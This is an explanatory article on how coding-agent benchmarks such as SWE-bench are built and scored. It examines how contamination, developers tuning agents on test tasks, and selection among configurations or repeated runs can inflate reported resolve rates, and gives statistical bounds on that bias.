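# Benchmark contamination and development-split tuning in evaluations of coding agents

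## How coding agents are scored and what can distort the score

A coding agent is a large language model joined to software that lets it read files, run commands and edit code by itself until it finishes a programming task. Developers compare these agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with an automatic check for success. The main score is usually the resolve rate, the percentage of tasks on which the agent's change to the code passes every test. The best-known benchmark, SWE-bench, consists of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects.

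A resolve rate can be too high for reasons that have little to do with programming skill. The model may have seen the solutions in its training data, which is called contamination. Or the agent's developers may have adjusted it over many trial runs until it did well on the same tasks that produce the reported score. The standard way to prevent such tuning is to do design work on a separate set of tasks, called a development split, and leave the test split untouched until the final run. The test score is then a fair estimate of how the agent does on that benchmark, but it may still overstate how the agent would do on other software work, so claims about that work need separate evidence.

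### From a GitHub issue to a score

On GitHub, a site that hosts open-source code, an issue is a ticket that reports a bug or requests a feature. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which the project's maintainers merge if they accept it. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the tasks in *SWE-bench* from existing fixes. They collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files, which left 11,407 candidates. For each candidate, they installed the repository as it stood before the fix, ran the pull request's tests, applied the human-written fix (the "gold patch") and ran the tests again. They kept the candidate only if at least one failing test then passed. They also removed candidates whose tests call functions or classes that the gold patch introduces, since nobody could guess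 those names from the issue. These filters left 2,294 tasks.

The agent receives the repository as it was before the fix and the text of the issue, along with any comments that predate the pull request's first commit. It does not receive the tests. Some of these are fail-to-pass tests, which fail on the old code and pass once the gold patch is applied, so they check for the requested change. The others are pass-to-pass tests, which pass both before and after the fix and catch changes that break something else. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. The agent gets credit for a task only if every test passes, and a missing test counts as a failure.

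One task comes from astropy, a Python library for astronomy. A user reported that astropy's reader for QDP files, a plain-text table format, accepted commands only in capital letters. It crashed on a file that began with `read serr 1 2`, although the QDP program ignores case. Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 the issue and the file that needed editing. The model found the pattern `READ [TS]ERR` in the code and rewrote it in lower case, so the pattern no longer matched capitals. The human fix made the pattern ignore case. It also made the reader accept "no" as well as "NO" for a missing value, a change not mentioned in the issue. The task has one fail-to-pass test and eight pass-to-pass tests. Claude 2's patch failed the fail-to-pass test and also broke existing behaviour, so it scored zero. A patch that fixed the bug but failed one of the eight pass-to-pass tests would also have scored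 zero.

The agent cannot see the tests while it works, but its developer can. Jimenez and colleagues published the tasks, gold patches and tests in one downloadable file. A developer can therefore run an agent on the test split as often as the budget allows, read the failures, change the agent and run it again.

### The harness

Between such runs, developers mostly change the harness, also called a scaffold, which consists of the prompts, tools, memory and control code through which the model works on a task. A resolve rate therefore describes a model and a harness together. Jimenez and colleagues used a minimal harness in which a search tool picked some files and the model wrote one patch. Their best model resolved 1.96% of the tasks. SWE-agent, their follow-up system and the first agent for this kind of work, reached 12.47%, according to the SWE-bench website. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench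 Verified* (2024) reports that the same model, GPT-4, scored 2.7% on the Lite subset of SWE-bench with an early retrieval harness and 28.3% with a harness named CodeR.

The number of things to adjust is large. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *OrcaLoca*, built a harness that specialises in finding the place in the code that needs fixing. In their reported run:

- the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, was 0.1 during the search;
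- the harness followed up the three most relevant methods in a class and the two most relevant items in a file;
- it kept 12 search results in the model's context;
- it then generated 40 candidate patches, one at temperature 0 and 39 at 0.8, and used tests to pick the one to submit.

Users can also switch several components on or off, change their priorities, and reword the prompts. Ten settings with two options each make 1,024 different harnesses. Changing the harness can raise the score. Yu and colleagues resolved 123 of the 300 Lite tasks with a harness that borrowed its patch-writing stage from an older one, Agentless, which resolved 104 with the same model.

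To compare models on a common setup, the maintainers of SWE-bench run every model in mini-SWE-agent, a bare loop in which the model issues shell commands. According to the SWE-bench page on Verified, they do not tune this setup for higher scores. Results from versions 1 and 2 of mini-SWE-agent are not necessarily comparable, because the way the model issues its commands changed. The research group Epoch AI runs its own harness, which it upgraded significantly in February 2026. Its *SWE-bench Verified* page gives results on the 484 of the 500 Verified tasks that work on its machines. Two published scores for one model on the same benchmark can therefore differ because of the harness, its version or the set of tasks used.

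### Splits, subsets and their overlap

Jimenez and colleagues provided separate material for training and tuning. The two subsets that developers most often report on, Lite and Verified, came later and are both drawn from the test split.

| Set | Tasks | Repositories | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training split | about 19,000 | 37 | Training models; tasks need not include tests |
| Development split | 225 | 6 | Tuning before the final run |
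| Test split | 2,294 | 12 | The reported score |
| Lite | 300 | 11 | Cheaper evaluation, subset of the test split |
| Verified | 500 | 12 | Human-checked evaluation, subset of the test split |

The test repositories appear in neither of the other splits. The web framework Django supplies 850 test tasks and the algebra system SymPy 386, together more than half the total. The development tasks come from pvlib (63), pydicom (56), sqlfluff (50), astroid (31), pyvista (16) and marshmallow (9). They were collected by the same procedure, but had to date from 2019 or later. Averaged over the repository figures in the paper, a gold patch changes about 79 lines in the development split and 33 in the test split. The harness that does best on the development split may therefore not do best on the test split. If so, the developer loses some performance, but this does not bias the test score.

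The SWE-bench maintainers designed Lite to contain short, self-contained bug fixes. They removed tasks with images or external links, descriptions under 40 words, gold patches that touch more than one file or make more than three separate edits, or tests that check error messages. They then sampled 300 test tasks from the rest, plus 23 development tasks. The development set is very small for tuning, since a single task moves the score by more than four percentage points. This is probably one reason developers tune on test tasks instead.

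OpenAI built Verified in 2024 to remove tasks that no agent could fairly solve. It hired 93 Python developers to review 1,699 randomly chosen test tasks, with three reviewers per task, and dropped a task if any of them found a serious fault in the issue text or the tests. In one scikit-learn task, the hidden test requires a deprecation warning with exact wording that the maintainers settled on during the pull request, and the issue contains no hint of it. The review removed 68.3% of the tasks, leaving roughly 540. OpenAI kept as many of the long ones as possible and sampled the rest at random to reach 500. The choice of subset strongly affects the score. GPT-4o, in its best harness, scored 16% on the full test split and 33.2% on Verified.

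Yu and colleagues count 93 tasks that appear in both Lite and Verified, or 31% of Lite and 19% of Verified. Two random draws of these sizes would share about 65, so the overlap is somewhat larger than expected by chance, presumably because both selections favour clearly written issues.

If a developer tunes a harness on Lite and reports the result on Verified, 93 of the 500 scored tasks were also used for tuning. If tuning raised the resolve rate on those 93 by ten points and had no effect on the rest, the Verified score would rise by 1.9 points, or about nine tasks. Tuning on Verified and reporting on Lite would add 3.1 points. Gains of this size can reorder a leaderboard. In January 2025, the top three entries on Lite had resolved 147, 146 and 145 tasks. Excluding the shared tasks from the reported score would remove the effect of this overlap, but the other 407 Verified tasks would still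 come from the same 12 repositories. A prompt that explains how to run Django's tests, written after repeated failures on Lite, would therefore still help on Verified.

Yu and colleagues' own use of the 93 tasks is a milder case. They switched off one component of their harness at a time and counted how often it still found the right function. The full version found it in 71 of the 93 tasks, and the reduced versions in 66 to 68. Their headline result is on Lite, which contains all 93 tasks. Such an experiment can be run after the design is final, and they do not say that they used it to choose components. If they had, they would have based the design partly on results from nearly a third of the tasks in their headline evaluation.

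Benchmarks often overlap in this way, mostly because full runs are expensive. *SWE-Replay* (2026) describes Verified mini, a 50-task subset of Verified. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) mentions a version of Lite with 45 improved issue descriptions, so tuning on that version means tuning on Lite. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for comparing harnesses, includes an 80-task Lite version for quick checks during prompt editing and debugging, and recommends the full 350 tasks for final reporting. Because the 350 tasks include those 80, a developer who follows the recommendation has tuned on 23% of the final test.

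### Three routes to an overstated result

Readers draw three conclusions from a high resolve rate: that the system will resolve about the same share of new tasks from the same source, that it will beat systems with lower scores, and that it is good at software work in general. Contamination, tuning on the scored tasks, and a design fitted to one style of benchmark each weaken a different combination of these conclusions.

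Contamination can occur even when an agent's developer is careful. The issues and their fixes are public on GitHub, and when OpenAI released Verified, it warned that models trained on internet text had likely seen them. It later audited Verified for this. *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) raises the same concern, that scores may reflect recall of training data. A model that had seen the pull request for the astropy task could know about the "NO" marker without working it out, and recall is almost the only way to pass the scikit-learn task.

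In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues looked for an effect of contamination by comparing tasks from before and after the start of that year. Most models did about equally well on both; Claude 2 resolved 4.87% of the older tasks and 4.23% of the newer ones. This is only weak evidence against contamination, because the models could solve almost none of the tasks and only 244 tasks dated from 2023, so the 4.23% represents about ten solved tasks. Jimenez and colleagues also pointed out that their procedure can keep producing tasks newer than any model's training data, but Lite and Verified are fixed lists.

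A contaminated score is reproducible, since the same model will pass the same tasks again. But it does not predict how well the model will resolve new issues, even from the same repositories, and it does not measure general ability. Contamination also distorts the ranking of models that had different training data. It affects comparisons between two harnesses less when both use the same model, because the model remembers the same solutions in each, although those solutions can hide a real difference between the harnesses. A development split does not protect against contamination, because the exposure happened in training.

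Tuning on the scored tasks inflates the benchmark score even if the model has never seen a solution. When a developer tries many configurations and keeps the best one, its score on these 500 tasks is partly due to luck, and that part disappears on new tasks from the same source. Unequal tuning also distorts the ranking, because a team that tried 200 configurations on Verified has an advantage over a team that ran once, regardless of how good their agents are. Any claim about general ability based on the inflated score is too strong by at least as much. A development split prevents this if the developer does not tune on the test split.

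A system designed around one benchmark family, meaning benchmarks that share a construction recipe, source repositories or task format, can earn an accurate score that may not generalize beyond that family. For example, a harness may be able to edit only one file per task. This limit barely lowers its score on Lite, because the filters removed every task whose gold patch edits more than one file. Its Lite score is accurate, and both the score and its ranking against other systems would hold on new tasks that pass the same filters. But it would be a mistake to treat the score as a measure of general coding ability, or to expect the ranking to hold for work that spans several files. On Verified, Epoch AI finds that most tasks are simple bug fixes, and it describes the benchmark as a somewhat biased subset of real coding, with clearly written issues and unambiguous solutions.

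Lower scores on other benchmarks do not by themselves prove that an agent is overfitted to SWE-bench-style tasks. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) reported that models did consistently worse on SWE-Gym, a separate set of tasks built for training agents, and named overfitting of models and scaffolds to SWE-bench as one possible cause. But the SWE-Gym tasks also had larger gold patches and included sophisticated repositories such as pandas, so they may have been harder. SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks across more varied repositories and languages, but its tasks are also harder, so lower scores there are similarly ambiguous. SWE-bench's own development split cannot rule out this overfitting either. Its six repositories are all Python projects and its tasks were built the same way as the test tasks, so a harness tuned on them can earn an unbiased test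 score and still be overfitted to tasks of this type.

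## How SWE-agent was designed and tuned

The Princeton group behind SWE-bench also developed SWE-agent, and described in some detail which tasks they used to build it. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) noted that language models work badly in an ordinary Linux shell, which has no simple command for changing a few lines of a file and gives no feedback after a bad edit. So they kept the model unchanged and redesigned the commands it can issue and the text it receives in response. They call these commands and responses the agent-computer interface, which makes up most of SWE-agent's harness.

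In the finished version, the model sees a file 100 lines at a time and replaces a range of lines with a single `edit` command. A search returns at most 50 results. The harness keeps the last five command outputs in full and shrinks each older one to a single line to save space in the model's context.

### Hand-picked examples, then a sweep

Yang and colleagues designed the agent on the development split, in two stages. In the first, they ran it on "a small set of hand-picked examples", read what it did, and changed whatever hindered it. They do not report how many examples they used or how they picked them. The prompt contains six tips, which the team wrote after watching the agent fail on development tasks. One tip is to jump straight to line 583 instead of scrolling there. Another is that a command that failed once will fail again unless the model changes it. The prompt also includes the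 transcript of a successful run on a development task from the marshmallow repository, mainly to show the model how to format its commands.

In the second stage, the team ran a small grid search over three remaining settings: the number of lines in the file viewer, the amount of history given to the model, and the sampling temperature. They drew 37 tasks at random from the development split and ran every combination on them five times, with two models. The table gives the average resolve rates.

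| Temperature | Lines shown | History | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 100 | Full | 14.1% | 5.4% |
| 0.0 | 100 | Last five outputs | 15.1% | 8.1% |
| 0.0 | 200 | Full | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| 0.0 | 200 | Last five outputs | 10.8% | 7.1% |
| 0.2 | 100 | Full | 10.8% | 7.4% |
| 0.2 | 100 | Last five outputs | 12.4% | 8.1% |
| 0.2 | 200 | Full | 8.7% | 8.1% |
| 0.2 | 200 | Last five outputs | 10.8% | 6.8% |

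For GPT-4 Turbo, the best combination was temperature 0, 100 lines and the last five outputs. Its 15.1% is 28 successes in 185 attempts, against 26 for the runner-up, a margin that noise alone could easily produce. The evidence for the individual settings looks stronger, because showing 100 lines beat showing 200 whatever the other two settings were, and keeping only the last five outputs always beat keeping the full history. Claude 3 Opus's results show no such pattern. Three of its combinations tied at 8.1%, and one of them was also GPT-4 Turbo's best, so the team used that combination for both models.

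SWE-agent's documentation fits this account. The tool runs on a development split by default, and the instructions for switching to another split include the reminder that "obviously you shouldn't tune your model on the test dataset". The instructions also include the log of what appears to be one run from this sweep, in which the agent resolved 5 of the 37 tasks.

### From the development score to the test score

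With the settings fixed, SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo resolved 286 of the 2,294 test tasks (12.47%) and 54 of the 300 Lite tasks (18.0%). In the same harness, Claude 3 Opus resolved 10.46% of the full test split and 13.0% of Lite, although the team had developed the interface for GPT-4 Turbo. The best earlier result on the full test split was 3.8%, with the minimal harness from the SWE-bench paper.

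To separate the interface's effect from the model's, Yang and colleagues also ran GPT-4 Turbo in a plain Linux shell. This baseline resolved 11.0% of Lite with a worked example in the prompt and 7.3% without one. In the paper's introduction, they report a 10.7-percentage-point advantage for SWE-agent, measured against the weaker baseline. SWE-agent's own prompt includes a worked example, so the fairer comparison is with the stronger baseline, a gap of 7 points. Some of that gap may reflect effort rather than interface design, since the team describes rounds of tuning for SWE-agent and none for the shell.

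SWE-agent scored 15.1% on the development split and 12.47% on the test split, but the 2.6-point difference doesn't measure how much tuning inflated the development score, because the splits contain different tasks. Selection bias is the gap between the winning configuration's score on the tuning tasks and its expected score on new tasks from the same source. The test split has other repositories, older issues and, on average, much smaller gold patches. Such differences can easily move a score by more than 2.6 points. The same agent scored 5.5 points higher on Lite than on the full test split, and within Lite it resolved 26.3% of the Django tasks and 10.4% of the SymPy tasks.

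The true inflation is more than 2.6 points if the development tasks are harder, as their larger patches suggest, and less, possibly close to zero, if they are easier. Running the winning combination on the 188 development tasks outside the sweep, minus any that the team had already used as examples, would measure it directly. Yang and colleagues do not report such a run, or say whether the 37 tasks included any of their hand-picked examples, whose inclusion could have raised all eight scores.

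The sweep used no test tasks, so none of this affects the 12.47% score. The Lite score does not appear to be the best of several attempts either, since six runs with GPT-4 Turbo scored between 17.3% and 18.7%, with a mean of 17.9%. The team examined contamination separately by breaking down the results by the year of the issue.

### What a developer learns from watching examples

A lesson from a failed run on pvlib, a solar-energy library in the development split, may apply to programming in general or only to tasks like it. Yang and colleagues drew four lessons that are clearly general: commands should be simple, one command should do a whole step of work, feedback should be informative but short, and the interface should catch mistakes before they spread. None of these refers to Python or GitHub issues.

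The prompt is more specific. Its first tip is to reproduce the bug with a script, fix it, and run the script again. This suits bug reports with code snippets, in languages where a ten-line script runs immediately. It is less useful for feature requests or projects that take twenty minutes to compile. The prompt also includes a warning in capital letters about indentation, which must be exact in Python but is mostly cosmetic in Java.

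SWE-bench's tests can also shape an agent, because a developer who watches the resolve rate sees only what the tests catch. SWE-agent's successful patches added 5.7 lines on average, compared with 3.6 for the human fixes to the same tasks. Yang and colleagues attribute most of the extra length to leftover code from reproducing the bug. In one task from the requests library, the agent wrote its own conversion from bytes to text instead of using the project's existing function, and the patch still passed. A maintainer would probably have asked for changes in both cases, but the resolve rate gives a developer no reason to fix such habits.

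The automatic check on edits reflects both kinds of lesson. Agents often broke the indentation or added a stray bracket, then got stuck editing the same lines over and over. The team therefore made the `edit` command run flake8, a program that finds errors in Python code, after every change. If flake8 reports any of eight selected errors, the harness undoes the edit and shows the model the error, the code as it would have looked, and the original code. The team tried shorter messages and found that each part helped. Without the rejected code, for example, the model more often repeated the same edit.

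Rejecting broken edits early is mostly a general lesson, since models can make them in any language and rejecting them takes little compute. After a single failed edit, SWE-agent's chance of eventually getting the edit right fell from 90.5% to 57.2%. But the implementation works only for Python, and it assumes four-space indentation. One of the eight errors it checks for, E111, flags indentation that is not a multiple of four spaces. In a project that indents by two, the check as described would reject almost every edit, including correct ones. A team that only watches runs on projects with four-space indentation would never notice this problem.

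There is some evidence that the interface works beyond Python. Yang and colleagues also tested it on HumanEvalFix, a benchmark of short buggy functions, and changed only the worked example for each language. SWE-agent fixed 87.7% of the bugs in Python, 89.7% in JavaScript and 87.9% in Java, even though the error check covers only Python files. Each task consists of a single small file, so the benchmark barely tests search or navigation in a large project. Some of the lessons may also be specific to the models of 2024. According to the SWE-bench website, mini-SWE-agent, which has 100 lines of Python and almost none of this interface, scored 65% on Verified in July 2025.

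### Ablations on test tasks

An ablation removes or replaces one component at a time to measure how much each contributes. Yang and colleagues ran their ablations with GPT-4 Turbo on Lite, which consists of test tasks. The standard version of SWE-agent scored 18.0%.

| Component | Standard version | Alternatives and their scores |
|---|---|---|
| Editing | `edit` command with error check | No error check, 15.0%; no `edit` command, 10.3% |
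| Search | Short list of all results | No search commands, 15.7%; results one at a time, 12.0% |
| File viewer | 100 lines | 30 lines, 14.3%; whole file, 12.7% |
| History | Last five outputs | Full history, 15.0% |
| Worked example | Included | Left out, 16.3% |

The most surprising result was that a search tool showing one match at a time, as ordinary code editors do, performed worse than no search commands. The model tended to step through every match until it ran out of budget or context.

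All eight alternatives scored below the standard version. This would be expected if choices made on development tasks carried over to the test tasks, but also if the team had tried everything on Lite and kept the best ones. Yang and colleagues attribute the design to the development examples and describe the ablations as a way to analyse it. They do not say when they ran the ablations or whether any of the results led them to change the agent. An appendix mentions that they edited the configuration file both to improve the agent and to carry out the analyses, but does not say which came first.

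The first explanation seems more likely. The short history had already done better in the development sweep, and the team documents its use of development tasks at several other points. Even if the Lite results influenced the design, they would have had little effect on the headline score, because Lite makes up 13% of the full test split. A 3-point gain confined to the Lite tasks would raise the 12.47% by about 0.4 points.

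The analysis matters more for later agents. The team used a model to sort the unresolved Lite runs by type of failure, and published the breakdown along with detailed walkthroughs of individual test tasks. Anyone who uses these findings to design a new agent is learning from the test split, even if they tune the agent only on other data.

### What other developers disclosed

Other teams of the period wrote less about where their design choices came from. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, describe a fixed pipeline in which the model finds the code to change, writes 40 candidate patches, and writes tests that help to select one. They name no development split. With GPT-4o, Agentless resolved 96 of the 300 Lite tasks, or 32.0%, and the team compared alternative settings on the same 300 tasks:

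- Selecting the patch by majority vote alone resolved 77 tasks. Adding the project's existing tests raised this to 81, and adding the model's own tests raised it to 96.
- Three ways of handling the candidate locations for an edit resolved 85, 88 and 96 tasks.

The default setting did best both times. Xia and colleagues do not say whether they chose the defaults because of these results. If they did, the 96 includes some selection bias. They had seen Lite results before the design was final, since an earlier version of Agentless was already circulating with a Lite score of 27.3%. The only hint that they used development tasks is a sample test in the paper for sqlfluff, one of the six development repositories. Agentless also resolved 38.8% of Verified, more than any other GPT-4o agent in the comparison. This is some evidence that its Lite result was not mostly luck, although about a fifth of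 Verified is also in Lite.

Aider (2024), an open-source tool for programming by chatting with a model, resolved 79 Lite tasks, or 26.3%. Its developers stress that the tool never saw the hidden tests or the gold patches, and that they ran the hidden tests only to compute the final score. This rules out cheating by the agent, but not tuning by the developers between runs. They cite "earlier runs of the benchmark" as evidence that GPT-4o did better on it than Claude 3 Opus, and their reported setup always tries GPT-4o first. They do not say whether those runs led them to choose that order, and they name no development tasks. However, they credit the result mainly to features that they had already built for Aider's ordinary users, not for SWE-bench.

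*OpenHands* (2024), which describes a platform for general-purpose software agents, reports results on 15 benchmarks in its evaluation section and emphasises that one agent handled programming, web browsing and general questions with the same system prompt. The agent scored 26.0% on SWE-bench Lite with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A shared prompt makes it less likely that the agent fits only SWE-bench. But the section does not say which tasks the team used while writing that prompt, and a team can tune a shared prompt on test tasks too. The paper also points out that SWE-agent's worked example for HumanEvalFix was a solved problem from that benchmark's test set. This was a small lapse by Yang and colleagues, who were otherwise careful. They list only a test split for HumanEvalFix, so they had no development tasks to take an example from.

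With GPT-4o, SWE-agent resolved 18.3% of the Lite tasks, OpenHands 22.0%, Aider 25.0% and Agentless 32.0%. SWE-agent, whose developers documented their use of a development split, scored lowest. Tuning on test tasks could explain part of the gap, but so could the extra attempts that some of the other agents make. Aider retries a task up to six times until its checks pass, and Agentless picks from 40 patches, while SWE-agent gets one run. Over six separate runs with GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent resolved 32.7% of the Lite tasks at least once. If it had always picked a successful run when there was one, it would have had about the same score as Agentless without any further tuning.

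## The statistics of choosing the best configuration

The amount luck adds to a winning configuration's score depends mainly on how many versions the developer tried, how many tasks the score covers, and whether earlier scores influenced later versions. With about ten versions and 500 tasks, luck usually adds at most a few percentage points, about as much as many of the improvements developers report.

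### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose a configuration would solve a share p of all the tasks a source could supply. On a sample of n tasks, it scores p plus noise that averages zero. A developer scores k configurations and keeps the one with the highest score. A configuration can come first because its p is high or because its noise happened to be positive, so the winner's noise has a positive average, which is called the selection bias.

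The bias is largest when all k configurations are equally good, because noise alone then determines the winner. If the noise is independent and roughly normal, the top score exceeds the true rate by 0.56 standard deviations on average for two configurations, 1.42 for eight, 1.54 for ten and 2.75 for 200. The bias therefore grows slowly with the number of configurations. If one configuration is far better than the rest, it wins regardless of noise and the bias nearly vanishes.

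For a single run on n independent tasks, the standard deviation of the score is √(p(1 − p)/n). It is largest at p = 50%, where it equals 1/(2√n).

A general upper limit on the bias follows in two steps. The average of n independent task results, each between 0 and 1, varies no more (in the sense that matters here) than a normal variable with standard deviation 1/(2√n). The expected maximum of k such variables is at most √(2 ln k) standard deviations. Multiplying the two gives

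selection bias ≤ √(ln k / 2n).

| Tasks | Candidates | Expected bias if all are equal and solve 50% | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 8 | 11.7 points | 16.8 points |
| 37 | 200 | 22.6 points | 26.8 points |
| 500 | 8 | 3.2 points | 4.6 points |
| 500 | 200 | 6.1 points | 7.3 points |

The limit holds even if the candidates differ in quality or tend to succeed on the same tasks. But it assumes that the tasks are independent draws from one source, which is doubtful for SWE-bench, where more than half the test tasks come from two repositories. It also assumes that the developer listed the candidates before seeing any scores.

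This bias affects only the score that the developer used to choose. If the developer then runs the winner once on tasks that played no part in the choice, that second score may still be too high or too low by chance, but its noise averages zero. This matches the formula, where ln k is zero for one candidate. The bias returns if the developer runs all eight candidates on the test split and reports the best score.

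### The 37-task sweep

SWE-agent's development sweep is a good example because Yang and colleagues published the scores of all eight combinations. Each score is based on 185 runs, five on each of the same 37 tasks. With GPT-4 Turbo, the top two combinations succeeded in 28 and 26 runs, and the other six succeeded in between 16 and 23. The eight scores average 11.5%, with a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points.

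Even if the settings made no difference, the scores would vary by chance. With a true rate of 11.5% and 185 independent runs, the standard deviation would be √(0.115 × 0.885 / 185), or about 2.35 points. The best of eight identical configurations would score 11.5 + 1.42 × 2.35 = 14.8% on average, and the actual winner scored 15.1%. On this calculation, the sweep looks almost exactly like eight copies of the same agent, and the winning score is about 3.3 points too high.

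But the 185 runs are not independent, because they cover only 37 tasks. If all eight combinations always solved the same four tasks and never solved the other 33, they would all score 10.8%. As an estimate of the rate on new tasks, that score would still have a standard error of about five points. Sharing tasks therefore reduces the noise in comparisons between combinations to less than 2.35 points, but makes each score a noisier estimate for new tasks than that figure implies.

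The eight scores for Claude 3 Opus have a standard deviation of only 0.9 points, when independent runs would give about 1.9. If the noise for GPT-4 Turbo was also about half of what independent runs would give, much of its 2.2-point spread reflects real differences between the settings, and the bias from run-to-run luck is below 1.7 points.

Repeating the runs does not remove every kind of luck, though. A combination of settings may happen to suit one of the 37 tasks and solve it in all five runs while the other combinations fail. That adds 2.7 points to its score, more than the gap between first and second place, but is little evidence that it will do better on new tasks.

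Half of the combinations use temperature zero, at which the model in principle always picks its most likely next word. The five runs should then be identical, so the 185 runs would amount to only 37 distinct ones, and every success count would be a multiple of five. Three of the four temperature-zero counts for GPT-4 Turbo are 26, 28 and 17, so at least some repeats had different outcomes. The published averages do not show how many.

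A sweep this small is better suited to comparing settings than individual combinations. The four combinations that showed 100 lines of a file succeeded in 97 of 740 runs (13.1%), and the four that showed 200 lines succeeded in 73 (9.9%). If the runs were independent, this 3.2-point difference would be about two standard errors. The differences for history length and temperature are each 1.6 points, or about one standard error. The sweep therefore gives fair support for the shorter file view and weak support for the other two choices.

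### How much identical runs differ

Developers can also select among repeated runs of a single configuration. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve agents (three open-weight models, each with two harnesses and two temperatures) ten times each on all 500 Verified tasks. The standard deviation across each agent's runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points, and the gap between its best and worst runs was 2.2 to 6.0 points.

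The table shows what five of these agents would gain by reporting the best of ten runs.

| Model and harness | Temperature | Average | Worst run | Best run | Gain from reporting the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% | 21.4% | 26.4% | 2.5 points |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0 | 22.3% | 19.8% | 25.2% | 2.9 points |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% | 28.8% | 32.4% | 1.0 points |
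| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 0 | 20.4% | 18.2% | 21.4% | 1.0 points |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5% | 61.8% | 65.0% | 1.5 points |

These gains are close to the 1.54 standard deviations, or 1.1 to 2.8 points, that the formula predicts for ten equal candidates. A team that reports its best run would appear to beat both an equally good rival that ran once and its own previous version. Bjarnason and colleagues point out that papers often present improvements of two or three points based on single runs.

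Counting a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds raises the score far more than reporting the best full run. DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym harness solved an average of 34.4% of tasks per attempt, 52.9% in at least one of five attempts, and 15.5% in all five.

Setting the temperature to zero did not make the runs repeatable, and for some agents it increased the variation. The software that serves a model performs its arithmetic in an order that depends on the hardware and on what else it is processing, and the resulting tiny rounding differences can change which token (a word or part of one) is most likely. Two runs of Qwen3-32B on a Django task were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the first run, the agent looked only in the file where it expected the code to be, and put the new method in the wrong place.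 In the second, it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

In *WatchPoint* (2026), which tests agents on web development, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) changed between pass and fail across two identical runs at temperature zero. At that rate, the score on a 500-task benchmark would have a standard deviation of about 1.1 points across repeated runs, which is consistent with the results on Verified. On Terminal-Bench 2, a command-line benchmark with 89 tasks, the standard deviation would be about 2.5 points.

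Some newer models vary less from run to run. *EvoWeb* (2026) reports three runs of each proprietary model on 32 web applications, graded from 0 to 1. The standard deviation was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 and about 0.025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 were only 0.001 apart in the ranking. Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so the difference in variability between Fable 5 and the other two may be smaller than it appears.

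Variation between identical runs tends to come from a limited group of tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) describes five identical runs in which the agent passed 15 of 32 scenarios every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. Because many tasks are nearly certain successes or failures, identical runs vary less than the simple formula √(p(1 − p)/n) predicts. For Devstral-2, the formula gives 2.2 points, while the measured value is 1.1.

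Averaging several runs reduces this noise. According to *DeltaSelect* (2026), the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard requires at least five trials per task. Averaging that many trials cuts the run-to-run standard deviation by more than half, but it doesn't remove the advantage of a harness that suits those particular tasks.

Some differences between configurations are much larger than this noise. DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent averaged 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. A developer who picked the better setting from one run of each would almost certainly choose correctly, with almost no selection bias. Most late-stage tuning concerns smaller effects. For Devstral-2 in the same harness, the two temperatures averaged 63.5% and 63.8%.

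### When each score shapes the next candidate

The formula √(ln k / 2n) applies only when the developer fixed the list of candidates in advance. SWE-agent's final sweep meets this condition, but most harness design does not. A developer runs the agent, reads the failures, adds a tip to the prompt, runs it again, and keeps the tip if the score went up. This adaptive reuse can produce a much larger bias from the same number of runs.

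One reason is that luck can accumulate over a sequence of edits, whereas the winner from a fixed list benefits from one lucky draw. Each accepted tip may help with two or three particular tasks for reasons that do not carry over to others, and the agent keeps every tip, so these gains add up. Run-to-run luck does not add up in the same way, because it disappears when the developer runs the agent again.

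Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give an extreme example from machine learning competitions in which participants submit lists of answers and see only their scores. An attacker submits k lists of random answers to n yes-or-no questions, discards those that score below half, and takes the majority answer to each question from the rest. Each remaining list matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. This inflates the score by an amount proportional to √(k/n), whereas choosing the best of k lists fixed in advance inflates it in proportion to √(ln k / n). With 500 questions and 200 submissions, the combined list would score about 64% and the best single random list about 56%, though both would score 50% on new questions.

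Reusing held-out data can inflate a score even when nobody intends to cheat. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst following a common procedure on pure noise. The data had 10,000 variables and random labels, with 10,000 examples for training and another 10,000 held out for checking. The analyst kept variables that correlated with the label in both sets, combined the 500 strongest, and measured the combination's accuracy on the same held-out examples. The measured accuracy was above 63%, although no method could have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst had used the held-out examples only twice, once to check the variables and once to check the result, but the first check covered thousands of variables.

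The guarantee weakens quickly when the developer uses each score to decide what to try next. A run on n tasks has n + 1 possible scores, and the developer may react differently to each. Ten rounds on 500 tasks could therefore lead to any of about 501⁹ final configurations, and the formula has to cover all of them even though the developer builds only ten. This raises the upper limit from 4.8 points for ten fixed candidates to about 24 points. Ordinary development will rarely approach this worst case, but the number of runs alone no longer gives a useful guarantee.

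### Limiting the feedback

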